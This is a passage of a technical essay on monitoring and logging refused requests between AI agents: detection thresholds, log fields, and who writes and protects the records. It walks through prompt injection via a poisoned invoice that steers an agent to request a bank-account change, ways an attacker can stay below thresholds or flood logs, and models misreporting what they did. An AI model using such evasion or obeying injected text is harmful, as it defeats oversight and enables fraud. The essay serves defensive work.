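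These rates are invented, and the real difference could be much smaller. An attacker who hides text in invoices sent to many companies is like the scanner, and will often ask for things that a particular agent isn't allowed to have. An attacker who knows the company could choose requests that stay within the agent's permissions, and a compromised agent can read Agent Cards to find out which requests other agents accept. Nobody knows how common each kind of attacker will be.

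Even if the difference is large, a second difficulty remains, known as the base-rate problem. Healthy agents vastly outnumber compromised ones, so a detector that is rarely wrong about any one request can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculated the effect for a small computer network that produced a million audit records a day, of which 20 came from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per thousand harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

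For a fleet of agents, assume the following:

- The company runs 1,000 agents, which together receive 500 refusals a day.
- Five of the refused requests are hostile and 495 are harmless.
- A detector examines each refused request. It catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

If 5 of 500 daily requests are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will produce 4.5 correct alerts and 24.75 false alerts a day on average. About 15% of its alerts will be correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of harmless requests.

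That is a demanding standard for software that judges text. Paul and Nandy used a classifier that looks for instructions hidden in messages between agents, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. A typical task in their system involved 15 messages. If the classifier checked each message once and its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm in about three in ten tasks.

### Counting refusals per agent

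Counting how many refusals each agent receives works better than judging each request. In the example, a healthy agent receives 0.5 refusals a day on average. If the refusals are independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of this kind. The probability that an agent with an average of λ receives exactly k refusals in a day is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

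With λ = 0.5, a healthy agent has a probability of about 0.00017 of reaching five refusals in a day. Across 1,000 agents, that makes 0.17 false alarms a day, or one about every six days. The choice of threshold makes a big difference:

| Refusals in a day that trigger an alert | Expected false alarms per day, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.014 |

If one compromised agent makes all five hostile requests on the same day, it sets off the alert, and about 85% of the alerts on such days will be correct. The base rate still matters, because if this happens only once in 100 days, the company will see about 17 false alarms for each real one. Even so, 18 alerts in 100 days is fewer than the request-by-request detector produces in a single day. The table also shows that if the company stopped every caller at its third refusal, as in the probing example, it would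 interrupt about 14 healthy agents a day.

The calculation fails if refusals come in bursts, which they often do because programs commonly retry a failed request several times within a second. Suppose a healthy agent runs into a problem that causes refusals once every ten days on average, and each problem produces five refused attempts. The average is still 0.5 refusals a day, but nearly 10% of agents will have a problem on any given day, so the company will get about 95 false alarms a day instead of 0.17.

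A company could remedy this by keeping one count of distinct refused requests and another of all refused attempts, with a much higher threshold for the second. Counting only distinct requests would hide an attacker who repeats one request until a model gives in, as happened in the A2A experiment. It also helps to look at what happened between refusals. Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, reduced false alarms by processing a computer's successful and failed connections in the order it made them, instead of assuming that new connections would fail.

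An attacker can also stay below any fixed threshold. A compromised agent that made four hostile requests a day could ask 20 other agents in five days. However, one ordinary refusal on any of those days would bring that day's total to the threshold of five, and the chance of this happening at least once is about 92%. At one request a day, asking all 20 agents would take 20 days, but the chance of reaching the threshold would be only about 3%.

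A second count over a longer period would catch the slower attacker. In 30 days a healthy agent receives 15 refusals on average, and 20 more would bring the total to about 35. Fewer than one healthy agent in 100,000 would reach that total by chance. But the attacker may find a willing agent well before the month ends. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) report in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* that tests which adapt to a computer's behaviour have significant advantages over fixed thresholds, although they studied fast attacks, not patient ones.

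Agents that exist for only a few minutes are even harder to monitor because they have no daily average to compare with. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) addresses the related problem of networks whose computers come and go. For short-lived agents, a company could count refused requests by role, so that every copy of the reader agent adds to the same total. It would then need a higher threshold, and it would not know at first which copy was responsible.

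### Acting on an alert in time

People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm long before half its warnings were false. He expected security staff to learn to ignore such a system even if they had time to investigate every alert. He also mentions advice from 1948 that burglars should attack a building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

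This evidence is old and indirect, and none of it concerns people who supervise AI agents. The workload is easier to estimate. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, someone would spend almost five hours a day on the 29 daily alerts from the request-by-request detector, mostly checking harmless requests. One alert every six days would take almost no time, and whoever received it would be more likely to take it seriously. An attacker who knew this might flood the log with harmless refusals.

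An attack could also spread faster than a security officer can read the log. *AgentWorm* estimates that an attack could reach nearly every agent in a network within about five rounds of interaction, if each agent had five contacts and every agent ran a model that complied as readily as MiniMax-M2.5. A round can take seconds.

Software can respond before a person does, provided that the response is easy to undo. After three refusals, a gateway could limit the reader to the agents it normally contacts, or hold any payment that depends on its work. After five, it could pause the reader and notify a person. The 14 healthy agents that reach three refusals each day would be delayed but would keep working. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related proposal for computer networks. It proposes policies that wait before responding, because responding to every signal is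 expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

The time available to act depends on the harm. Malware can take over a computer within seconds, so an alert will often come too late. If the invoice company pays its suppliers every Friday, a clerk who sees the refusal on Thursday can still check the reader's other invoices. For slow processes like this, the premise that someone can act in time is quite plausible.

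### The case for watching granted requests

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that refusals are the wrong thing to watch. A refused request has done no harm and shows that the control worked. The harm comes from out-of-scope requests that a receiver grants, and staff who spend their day on refusals aren't looking for those. The sceptic is right about where the harm comes from. If a company had time to examine only one kind of request thoroughly, and could reliably recognise the harmful ones, it should examine granted requests.

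Improperly granted requests are hard to find. If receivers refuse 5% of requests, or 500 a day, they grant the other 9,500, and nothing marks the few that they should have refused. Refusals give an investigator a place to start. In the probing example, about 92% of the callers that eventually succeed are refused at least once first. An investigator who follows up such a refusal by reading the same agent's later requests has a good chance of finding the one that got through.

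The other 8% succeed at the first attempt, so they leave no refusal. To find these, the company has to review grants, perhaps by checking a random sample and every request for a sensitive operation such as changing a bank account. The test for port scans also needs records of both grants and refusals, since a successful attempt lowers the suspicion that a failed one raises. An agent with five refusals is probably healthy if it also has 200 grants, but probably not if it has none.

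In the blog post *The Silent Security Crisis*, Black, a practitioner, claims that most multi-agent systems log successful requests in detail and keep almost nothing about rejected ones. He gives no data, so this is an opinion, but it is consistent with logging features that developers designed to find faults.

### Suspicious patterns

Several patterns across many requests are more telling than any single refusal. All of them have innocent explanations as well:

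| Pattern | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One caller asks many receivers for the same thing | A compromised agent is looking for one that will agree | Its instructions don't specify which agent to ask |
| Many callers make the same unusual request | The same injected text has reached all of them | A faulty update has changed their instructions |
| A caller rewords a request after a refusal | It is trying to get past the receiver's judgement | The receiver misunderstood the original wording |
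| A refused request returns through another agent or tool | It is looking for a confused deputy | The task has found its way to an agent with the proper authority |

One caller sending requests to many receivers resembles a port scan. Paul and Nandy tested a monitor that would detect this pattern, along with other departures from the expected flow of messages, such as unusual recipients or volumes. It caught 84% of attacks that manipulated the orchestrator. On its own, it was much less effective against other message-based attacks, reducing their success rate only from 31% to 24%, perhaps because poisoned text can travel between two agents that normally exchange messages. Paul and Nandy don't report the monitor's false alarm rate.

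When many callers make the same odd request, defenders can recognise the attack by what is requested. Singh, Patil and Ricci (2024) studied four years of login records from more than 500 servers and found that attackers could be recognised by the user names they tried. A defence based on lists of those names blocked 99.5% of the attacks, even though they came from many addresses. A company could keep a similar list of operations that its agents have no reason to request. If three copies of the reader ask for a change of bank account on the same morning, none of them will reach a threshold of five refusals, but the request is unusual enough that three refusals justify an alert.

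Rewording is harder to detect automatically, since two messages can ask for the same thing in different words. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to get around refusals among the signs of misuse. It also proposes searching for requests with nearly identical meanings, but to catch attackers who slightly alter a resource-intensive query so that the system has to process it again. The same search could link a refused request to its later versions, though it would need to tolerate larger differences in wording.

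A refused request that comes back through another agent is the hardest to spot, because the caller has changed. Suppose the reader agent, after being refused, adds a note to the invoice figures saying that the supplier's bank details are out of date. The orchestrator reads the note and asks the payments agent to correct them. In the payments agent's records, this is the orchestrator's first refused request of the day, and it looks like a simple mistake. Someone who also had the reader agent's earlier request would see that both requests involve the same supplier and new account, and that both began with the same invoice.

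## What each log record should contain

An investigator can connect the reader agent's refused request with the orchestrator's later one only if both records include the supplier, the new account number and the invoice behind them. The software has to write these details down before anyone knows there will be an investigation, so it helps to start from the questions people are likely to ask later. No standard for such records seems to exist yet, but the published proposals overlap enough to suggest eight groups of fields:

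| Fields | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Time and correlation identifiers | When the request arrived, and which other records belong to the same task |
| Caller's identity and how the receiver verified it | Which agent asked, and whether another program could have posed as it |
| Principal and delegation chain | On whose behalf the agent asked, and through which agents the authority had passed |
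| Operation and resource, declared or inferred | What the caller wanted, and how certain that is |
| Scope and policy version in force | What the caller was allowed to ask for at that moment |
| Decision, reason code, and rule or model | What the receiver decided and why, and whether it would decide the same way again |
| Reply, and any actions before it | What the caller learned, and whether anything changed |
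| Related requests and the input behind them | Whether the caller had tried before, and where the instruction came from |

Granted requests need the same fields. Otherwise nobody can easily compare a refusal with a grant of the same request a minute later.

### Time and correlation identifiers

Timestamps alone can't always put records in order, because clocks on different machines disagree slightly and two records can share the same time. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, each process in Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running groups of agents, numbers its audit records from 1. Every record also includes a random identifier for the process, so the two values together identify a single record. The order of records from different processes still depends on their clocks.

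Missing timestamps can also cause false alarms. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed recorded agent runs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The recordings never included timestamps and rarely included approvals. The software caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

The 2025 A2A documentation advises both sides to log task, session and correlation identifiers, and to pass a trace identifier from system to system in the headers of each web request. A task identifier isn't enough to link records across agents, because under the A2A Project's specification the receiving server creates a new one for each task. The reader's task with the payments agent therefore has a different identifier from the orchestrator's task with the reader. A company can link the two tasks by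 putting its own value in the metadata field that A2A leaves open for custom data, or by using the trace identifier, though engineers may not have kept the trace itself.

### Caller, principal and delegation chain

According to the A2A documentation, the caller's identity travels in the web request's headers and not in the message, so a company that stores only the messages loses the caller's name. The name in the record has to come from the verified credential, because a sentence such as "this is the orchestrator" in the message proves nothing. The record should also show how the receiver verified the caller, so that if a key is found to have been stolen, the company can search for every request that relied on it.

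Recording the version of the caller's model and instructions also helps identify the cause of an odd request. If several copies of the reader agent make the same request and all run a version released the night before, the update is probably faulty. If they run different versions, the cause is more likely to be something they all read.

Even a fully authenticated request may be impossible to trace to a person. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They recommend recording the person's original instruction and the delegation chain as it stood at the time of the call, instead of only the final token. A signed token proves that a key holder delegated authority, but not that the person intended this particular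 action.

The record should give each approval an identifier and a count of how often agents have used it. Shah and Kathrotia explain that an agent can execute one approval several times if it retries, delegates or resumes after a crash, even if each attempt uses a fresh token. If the accounts staff approved one change of bank account and two requests relied on that approval, the count would reveal the second request.

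### Operation, scope and policy version

For an MCP request, the record can copy the tool's name. For an A2A message, the record should show whether the operation was inferred. If a model inferred it, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the model's prompt and output so that an auditor can examine them. The record should include both the declared and the inferred operation if the caller also declared one.

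If a message contains several requests, the log record should include a decision for each. ATH Protocol's *Audit logging*, part of a proposal for authorising agents to use services such as email, has separate lists for the permissions an agent requested, received and did not receive. In its sample record, an agent asks to read and send mail but is only allowed to read it. The record includes the reason for the refusal, but the event is named "access_granted", so a search for denials by event name would miss it.

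The recorded scope has to be the one in force at the time of the request. If the company later widens the reader's permissions, an auditor who compares the earlier refusal with the new permissions would think the refusal was a mistake. The record can give a policy version number instead of copying every rule, but only if the company keeps the old versions.

### Decision and reason code

A short fixed code is easier to search for than a sentence. Solace provides stable codes, such as "expired_token", for failed authentication at its web entry points. For failures inside an agent's task, the reason comes from the underlying error message, which may change between releases. Solace therefore advises customers to base alerts on the stable codes first. When a tool call is refused, the record lists the required permissions but has no reason code.

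A company could base its own codes on which of the three conditions for scope a request fails: the principal lacks the authority, nobody delegated it to the caller, or the task doesn't need it. It would need other codes for an expired credential, a missing skill, an unclear request and a pause for approval. The request to change the bank account fails the second and third conditions, but software often stops at the first failure, so the record should show which checks it ran.

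The record should also show whether a rule or a model made the decision, because a model's refusal is a reason to check whether the same request was later granted. In some designs that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a model only extracts details such as the operation and the resource, and a fixed rule decides. The record should then cover both steps, because the model may extract the wrong details even if the rule is sound.

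### Reply, retries and source

Each record should contain the receiver's exact reply, because a caller that rewords its request is responding to that reply. It should also list any tools the receiver called before refusing.

Each retry after an A2A rejection is a new task, so the record of a retry should point back to the record of the earlier attempt. Linking in this direction means nobody has to edit a finished record. The A2A Project's specification has a field where the caller should list related tasks, but a compromised caller can leave it empty. The company's software therefore has to look for links itself, for example by searching for earlier requests about the same supplier. Message identifiers help distinguish an automatic resend from a new attempt.

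The source of a request is harder to record because the receiver usually can't see it. The payments agent receives the reader's message but not the invoice. Surapani and colleagues give the similar example of an email service that receives a valid token and an outside recipient's address, but not the document that prompted the email. The reader's side therefore has to record which documents were in the model's context, and the correlation identifier joins the two records. Even then, finding an invoice in the context doesn't prove that it caused the request, especially if the model had read ten other documents. Surapani and colleagues consider these links the part of the log that takes the most resources to record and search, and suggest keeping them in full only for high-risk actions.

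### The refused bank-account change

Here is a complete record of the reader's request. The last two rows come from the reader's side.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record | Payments process 7f3, number 48213 |
| Received and decided | 2026-10-06, 09:14:07.312 and 09:14:08.941 UTC |
| Correlation identifier | invoice-run-0412 |
| A2A identifiers | Message m-5520, task t-88c1 |
| Caller | Reader agent, copy 3 |
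| Verification | Signed token from the company's identity service, token identifier k-9034, valid |
| Principal | Accounts clerk A-17 |
| Delegation chain | A-17, then orchestrator, then reader |
| Original instruction | "Match this invoice to its purchase order" |
| Operation | Change bank account, inferred by a model |
| Resource | Supplier 2291, bank account on file |
| Caller's scope | Look up the purchase order on invoice 0412 |
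| Policy version | 41 |
| Approval | None |
| Decision | Refused in full |
| Reason code | NOT_DELEGATED (the task check did not run) |
| Decided by | Fixed rule 12, using the model's reading of the message |
| Model's prompt and output | Restricted store, item 7716 |
| Tools called before the reply | None |
| Reply | Task rejected: "Permission to change bank accounts is missing" |
| Earlier attempts | None found |
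| Request text | Restricted store, item 7717 |
| New account number | Keyed hash 4be1…c09 |
| Caller's version | Reader model and instructions, release 18 |
| Input behind the request | Invoice 0412, from an outside email, untrusted, with a digest of the file |

Many systems would write only this:

`2026-10-06 09:14:08 payments-agent: access denied`

The two differ in what they offer the people who might ask about the request:

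| Question | Complete record | Bare line |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: why did the reader send this? | Leads to the invoice and the reader's instructions | Doesn't identify the reader |
| Security team: which other invoices contain the same text? | Gives an invoice to examine and an account to search for | Gives nothing to search for |
| Head of accounts: did any bank details change? | Not as a result of this request | Doesn't mention bank details |
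| Auditor: did the limit on the reader work? | Yes, for this request, under rule 12 | Shows a refusal, but not whose request or under which rule |

With the bare line, an engineer could still search the debugging traces from the same second, if the company has kept them and few other requests arrived then. Even the complete record covers only one request, so the head of accounts would still have to check the accounting system for changes made by any other route.

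### Published formats

Surapani and colleagues list fields close to the eight groups: the original instruction, the delegation chain and scope, the tool's inputs and outputs, the decision with the matching rule, and links to sources. In their example of a refusal, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point refuses the assistant's attempts to read the salary and send an email because neither is within the task's scope. The record includes the redacted arguments, the rule and the untrusted sources involved. The user can then read a plain-language version and confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow the scope.

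Shah and Kathrotia start from the software that surrounds a model, which they call the harness. They want it to write a record whenever information moves between the model's context, its history, its long-term memory and the outside world, or from one agent to a sub-agent. All these records share six groups of fields:

1. The kind of transfer, step, session and time, with a digest of the previous record.
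2. The component that acted, the responsible principal and the authorisation in force.
3. The inputs, with their digests and labels for trust and sensitivity.
4. The outputs, with the same details and pointers to the full text.
5. The checks and their results, with each check marked as fixed or model-based.
6. For actions and rollbacks, the saved states of the systems involved.

A refusal would appear in this format as the result of a check. The record for a sub-agent includes the task and permissions it received, but there is no separate reason code.

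A2A's 2025 guidance recommends audit trails for events such as new tasks and important state changes but doesn't mention refusals. The later specification says agents should log authorisation denials, although it doesn't list the fields to record.

OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has conventions for recording an AI agent's steps. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these cover times, the roles of components and identifiers for tool calls, but leave out trust labels and how often agents have used an approval. They add that a company could send its fuller records through the same tracing software, so the missing fields don't require a separate system.

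Solace Agent Mesh already records refused requests from one agent to another, but the key fields listed in its documentation are a sequence number, a user and one agent's name, so the record may not identify both agents. The system logs refusals as warnings and access grants at the "debug" level, in the same output as its operational messages. An operator who discards debug messages to save space will keep the refusals and the records of completed tool calls but lose the grants.

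ABI-Core's *Audit & Compliance*, the documentation of a smaller agent framework, shows a sample of the record logged for every A2A call. The sample names both agents and has fields for the decision, the reason and a risk score, but none for the principal, task or operation.

| Source | Are refusals explicit? | Main gap for requests between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Surapani and colleagues | Yes | A list of fields, with no fixed format |
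| Shah and Kathrotia | Only as the result of a check | No separate reason code |
| A2A, 2025 guidance | No | Decision and reason |
| A2A Project, later specification | Yes | No list of fields |
| OpenTelemetry, as Shah and Kathrotia describe it | No | Approvals and sources |
| Solace | Yes | Operation and delegation chain |
| ATH Protocol, sample record | Yes | Task and delegation chain |
| ABI-Core, sample record | Yes | Principal, task and operation |

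### An experiment with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested whether better records help to find faults. They built software that writes their records and used it on 240 controlled runs of several steps each. Half were harmless and included approved sensitive actions and ordinary delegation. The other half contained faults of six kinds, with 20 runs for each:

- injected instructions with a false claim about their source
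- a user's restriction lost when the software shortened the conversation
- a stored memory stripped of the limits on its use
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old data on the model's server
- a sub-agent that broke its permissions or the rules on untrusted data

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with records in the OpenTelemetry style:

| Records | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
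|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their format, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Their full format | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style records contained no lasting record of approvals, so approved sensitive actions looked like violations and caused false alarms. The finding that a missing field can make innocent behaviour look suspicious is probably the most useful one for a company that logs requests between agents.

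Shah and Kathrotia also tested their own format with groups of fields removed. They could trace only 48.3% of faults to the right step without the links between inputs and outputs, 65.0% without the authorisation and server details, and 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after shortening. That is 60, 40 and 18 fewer runs than with the full format. Each kind of fault had 20 runs, so removing a group of fields seems to have made one or more kinds of fault almost untraceable.

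The high scores therefore partly reflect the design, since the same people chose the faults and the fields needed to find them. The experiment shows that the records contain enough information to trace anticipated faults, but not how well they would work for unfamiliar faults or in live systems, which Shah and Kathrotia say still need testing. Only one kind of fault involved sub-agents, and none of the tests measured whether records of refusals help an investigator. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none out of 120.

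A delegation record took only about 15 microseconds to write and averaged 530 bytes, so 10,000 requests a day would produce roughly 5 megabytes of records. Checks that call a model take much longer, and storing the full text of requests takes more space.

### Why the record should contain more than the reply

A healthy agent may keep repeating a failed request if it isn't told why the request failed. Under the A2A Project's specification, a server should identify the missing permission but must not reveal that a resource exists to a caller with no right to know. The server has to check the caller's authority before any lookup that could reveal this.

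As with hidden A2A tasks, the payments agent should therefore give the same reply for the confidential purchase order as for an order number that nobody has used. Only the records differ:

| Request | Reply to the reader | Reason in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank account | Permission to change bank accounts is missing | Nobody delegated this authority to the reader |
| Look up the confidential order | Order not found | The order exists, but the clerk may not see it |
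| Look up an unused order number | Order not found | No such order exists |

If the log contained only the replies, an investigator couldn't tell a search for confidential orders from a series of typing errors.

Some leaks are difficult to avoid. Google's *Authorization checks*, part of its guidance on software interfaces, describes a user who can't read a collection but can add items to it under names they choose. If the user picks a name already in use, the error reveals that the item exists. Google still advises checking only the permission for the requested operation, because accounting for related permissions is complicated and prone to leaks of its own. A company with such a system should record these errors, since a long series of them may be a search for hidden items.

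The reply should also leave out the model's reasoning. If the payments agent said it refused because the message didn't come from the accounts staff, the reader might claim that its next message did.

### Content and privacy

The text of a request is often the best evidence of what the caller wanted, but it may contain bank details, personal data or trade secrets. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a valuable target in its own right. A company can keep the content in three forms:

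| Form | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Reading the exact wording and reconsidering what it meant | Exposes everything in the message to anyone who can open it |
| Redacted copy | Following the request without its sensitive values | Redaction may miss something, and it may remove something an investigator needs |
| Keyed hash | Checking whether two records contain the same value | Doesn't reveal the value, and changes completely if one character differs |

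A keyed hash is a digest computed with a secret key. An ordinary digest would offer little protection for a bank account number. If account numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million of them, and a computer could calculate every digest within minutes. An outsider without the key can't do this with a keyed hash. The security team could still see that the reader and the orchestrator had asked for the same new account, as long as the software removed spaces and hyphens before hashing.

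Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and a separate store, with encryption or restricted access, for any text that a reviewer will need. Solace keeps all prompts, replies and tool arguments out of its audit records. This greatly reduces the privacy risk, and a record that names the tool can still be informative. Leaving out the text works less well for A2A, where the operation may appear only in the text. Without that text or a note of the inferred operation, a refused request to change a bank account looks the same in the log as a refused look-up.

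A reasonable compromise is to keep the structured fields for every request, but the full text only for refusals, sensitive operations and a random sample of other grants. The log would then lack the wording of some harmful requests that a receiver granted, but it would include the text an investigator is most likely to need. Data-protection law also affects how long the company may keep the text.

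The log should not contain usable credentials. Anyone who can read a valid token in a log can act as the agent until the token expires, and some tokens last for months. The record needs only the token's identifier, its issuer and the identity it established. The A2A Project's specification forbids credentials and personal data in logs unless they are necessary and properly protected. An agent may paste a key into the message itself, so the software should search the message text for credentials before storing it, as well as removing the header that carries the token.

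### Logged text as untrusted input

An attacker whose request fails has still written something into the company's log. If the reader copied the hidden instruction into its message, the restricted store now contains that instruction. If the company later asks a model to summarise the week's refusals, that model will read the instruction too, and it may have wider access than the reader had.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar experiment by Pasquini and colleagues on AI agents that manage computer systems. The researchers sent requests that left misleading text in the monitoring data. The agents read this text during their normal work, and it led them to compromise the systems they managed. Cleaning the data according to its expected structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal performance.

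Short fields can also carry an attack. Solace warns that user, tool and agent names may come from the request. In a plain text log, an attacker could put a line break in a name and follow it with a false entry, such as a record of an approval. Solace recommends JSON, a structured format in which software marks such characters so they stay inside their field. This protects the layout of the log, but a model can still treat the words in a field as an instruction.

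Claims in the text about its own origin need the same caution. In the study of replayed agent runs, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool's result to the call that requested it, instead of trusting any claim in the result about its source. In the invoice system, the software should label the invoice as outside material when it arrives, and the label should stay with anything the reader copies from it.

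A model that reviews refusals can do much of its work from codes, identifiers and counts, without the message text. If it needs the text, the company should give it no tools that can change anything, so that wrongly following an instruction in the text can affect only its summary.

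## Who writes the log and how it is protected

In the sample record of the refused bank-account change, the last two rows came from the reader's side when an attacker was steering the reader. If the reader's model had written those rows itself, the attacker could have dictated them and sent the investigator to the wrong invoice. The value of a record therefore depends on what wrote it and who could change it afterwards.

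### Four possible writers

The calling agent, the receiving agent's model, the enforcement point or a separate observer with a copy of the traffic could each write the record. Each can go wrong:

| Writer | How a false record could arise | How a request could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calling agent | An attacker who steers the agent also steers its account | The agent leaves out the request it shouldn't have made |
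| Receiving model | The model misreads the message, or hidden text in the message steers it | The model ignores the request, or a gateway refuses it first |
| Enforcement point | Its rules or tool descriptions are wrong | The agents use a route that avoids it |
| Separate observer | It has the messages but must infer the decisions | It stops working while the traffic continues, or the agents use another route |

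The caller is the worst choice to write the log, since the log exists largely to catch callers that misbehave. The receiving model may be working properly, but it has to read the caller's text, which could include an instruction about what to log. Shah and Kathrotia similarly argue that, for agents in general, ordinary program code should write each record and add it to a store that the agent cannot modify, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

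An enforcement point that applies fixed rules is code of this kind, so the wording of a message doesn't affect whether it writes a record. It can also hold a request until the store confirms it has the record, but a fault in the store would then stop the company's invoices. That risk is probably acceptable for changes of bank account, but less so for look-ups.

Such software can still make mistakes. Surapani and colleagues warn that the audit trail may misrepresent events if a tool's description no longer matches what the tool does. For example, if an update allowed a "look up order" tool to edit orders as well, the log would show a look-up even when the tool had edited an order. They recommend tying each tool to a version and a digest of its description, and reviewing the rules whenever either changes.

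An observer that keeps its own record is a useful addition to the agents' logs. a2a-testbed's *The Observer Pattern*, a developer's project page, points out that A2A defines only a sender and a receiver. The project's test software sends a copy of every message to an observer that is not in the path between the agents. The observer can then check, for example, that every request for consent led to an entry in the audit trail, which no agent could establish from its own traffic. According to the page, this observer is for testing and is not a security mechanism. In live systems, an external proxy in front of every agent could do the same work without the agents' cooperation, which matters when one of them is compromised.

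### The position of the enforcement point

What an enforcement point can record depends on where it sits. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with their calendar assistant and the email that a malicious invitation prompted:

| Position | What it could record | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its inputs | The source of those inputs, and calls that a sub-agent makes by another route |
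| Around the email tool | The outside recipient | The invitation that prompted the email |
| At the email service | A valid token and the outside recipient | The user's task, unless the token includes it |
| In the orchestrator, with a record of sources | The task, the invitation and the attempted email | Calls that bypass the orchestrator |

They conclude that no single position covers both the whole workflow and the final boundary, so a company needs checks in at least two places. The invoice company could put them in the gateway in front of the payments agent and in the software that runs the reader. That software loads each invoice into the model's context, so it can record which invoice the model had read. It should write the last two rows of the sample record.

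This works only if the reader can't alter the software that runs it. An agent with access to its own machine's command line might be able to, so the company should run the logging software under a separate account or on another machine. The company also has to store the log outside anything a recovery would restore. Shah and Kathrotia note that rolling an agent back cuts off its session history. If the company restored the reader to its state at nine o'clock, a log kept in that history would lose the refusal at 9:14.

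### The model's own account

Software can record that a message arrived and that the payments agent didn't call the accounting system, but only the model can supply its interpretation of the message and its reason for refusing. The stated reason may not be the real cause, but it's often the quickest way to find a misunderstanding. If the payments agent refused a look-up because it mistook the message for a request to edit the order, an engineer could see the mistake at once and correct the agent's instructions.

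The model's account is also useful when it is wrong. If a model reports that it declined a request, but the software recorded a tool call before the refusal (the pattern Red Hat tests for), the contradiction is a reason to investigate. The log should therefore keep the two accounts in separate fields and label which one the model wrote.

Model makers limit how much of this account a company can get. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, says that some models reason in hidden text that developers may see only in summary, if at all. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document, Claude should be open about declining a task but doesn't have to give its reasons. A company that wants a reason for every refusal should ask for one in the agent's instructions, preferably chosen from a short list of codes.

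### Instructions from other agents

The two documents also affect how a receiving model treats a request from another agent. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own fundamental rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

Under this scheme, the authority of one agent's message to another depends on the role that the developer's application gives it. OpenAI describes the "user" role as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to provide. If the invoice company's software delivered the reader's message as a user message, the payments agent would give it a user's authority, but it would have none if it arrived as the output of a tool. A developer could easily choose the user role because A2A has its own "user" label, which means only that a message came from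 the client.

Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic, operators and users) from everyone else in a conversation. Which group an agent belongs to depends on its role. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat their replies as information. Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from agents that are not its principals, and it may treat those agents with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial.

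If the payments agent ran on Claude, it would normally treat a message from the reader as information, but it could treat one from the orchestrator as an instruction. A refused request would then carry more authority if it came back through the orchestrator. The company therefore still needs to check requests against what the original task allows, whichever agent sends them.

The companies also differ on how a model should treat instructions that have no authority. OpenAI wants the model to ignore them in most cases, while Anthropic wants Claude to take their presence into account. A model that ignores a request may finish its other work without mentioning it, which leaves no refusal to log. This is another reason to have software record the request when it arrives. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

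### Whether the agent should alert a person

A receiving agent could also report a suspicious request to a person. The payments agent had the request at 9:14, long before the reader's count could have reached the threshold of five refusals. The agent could also explain what was odd about the message, which a counter cannot do.

Anthropic's constitution gives this some support. It discusses a case in which Claude, in the middle of a task, finds evidence that an operator is committing a massive fraud. Anthropic generally prefers Claude to raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue, and gives several reasons for caution about anything more drastic:

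- Claude often doesn't know the wider situation, including whether someone is already dealing with the problem.
- It can't always verify claims or consult colleagues before it acts.
- Somebody may be deceiving it in order to provoke a harmful intervention.
- Many copies may make the same mistake.
- A series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion.

These are good reasons not to let the payments agent freeze a supplier's account on its own judgement, but much weaker reasons not to let it send the security team a note, which a person can dismiss.

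The agent needs somewhere to send such a note, though. Anthropic observes that operators often aren't watching a conversation as it happens, and that some automated systems have no human user. In the invoice system, if the payments agent raised its concern in its reply, only the compromised reader agent would receive it.

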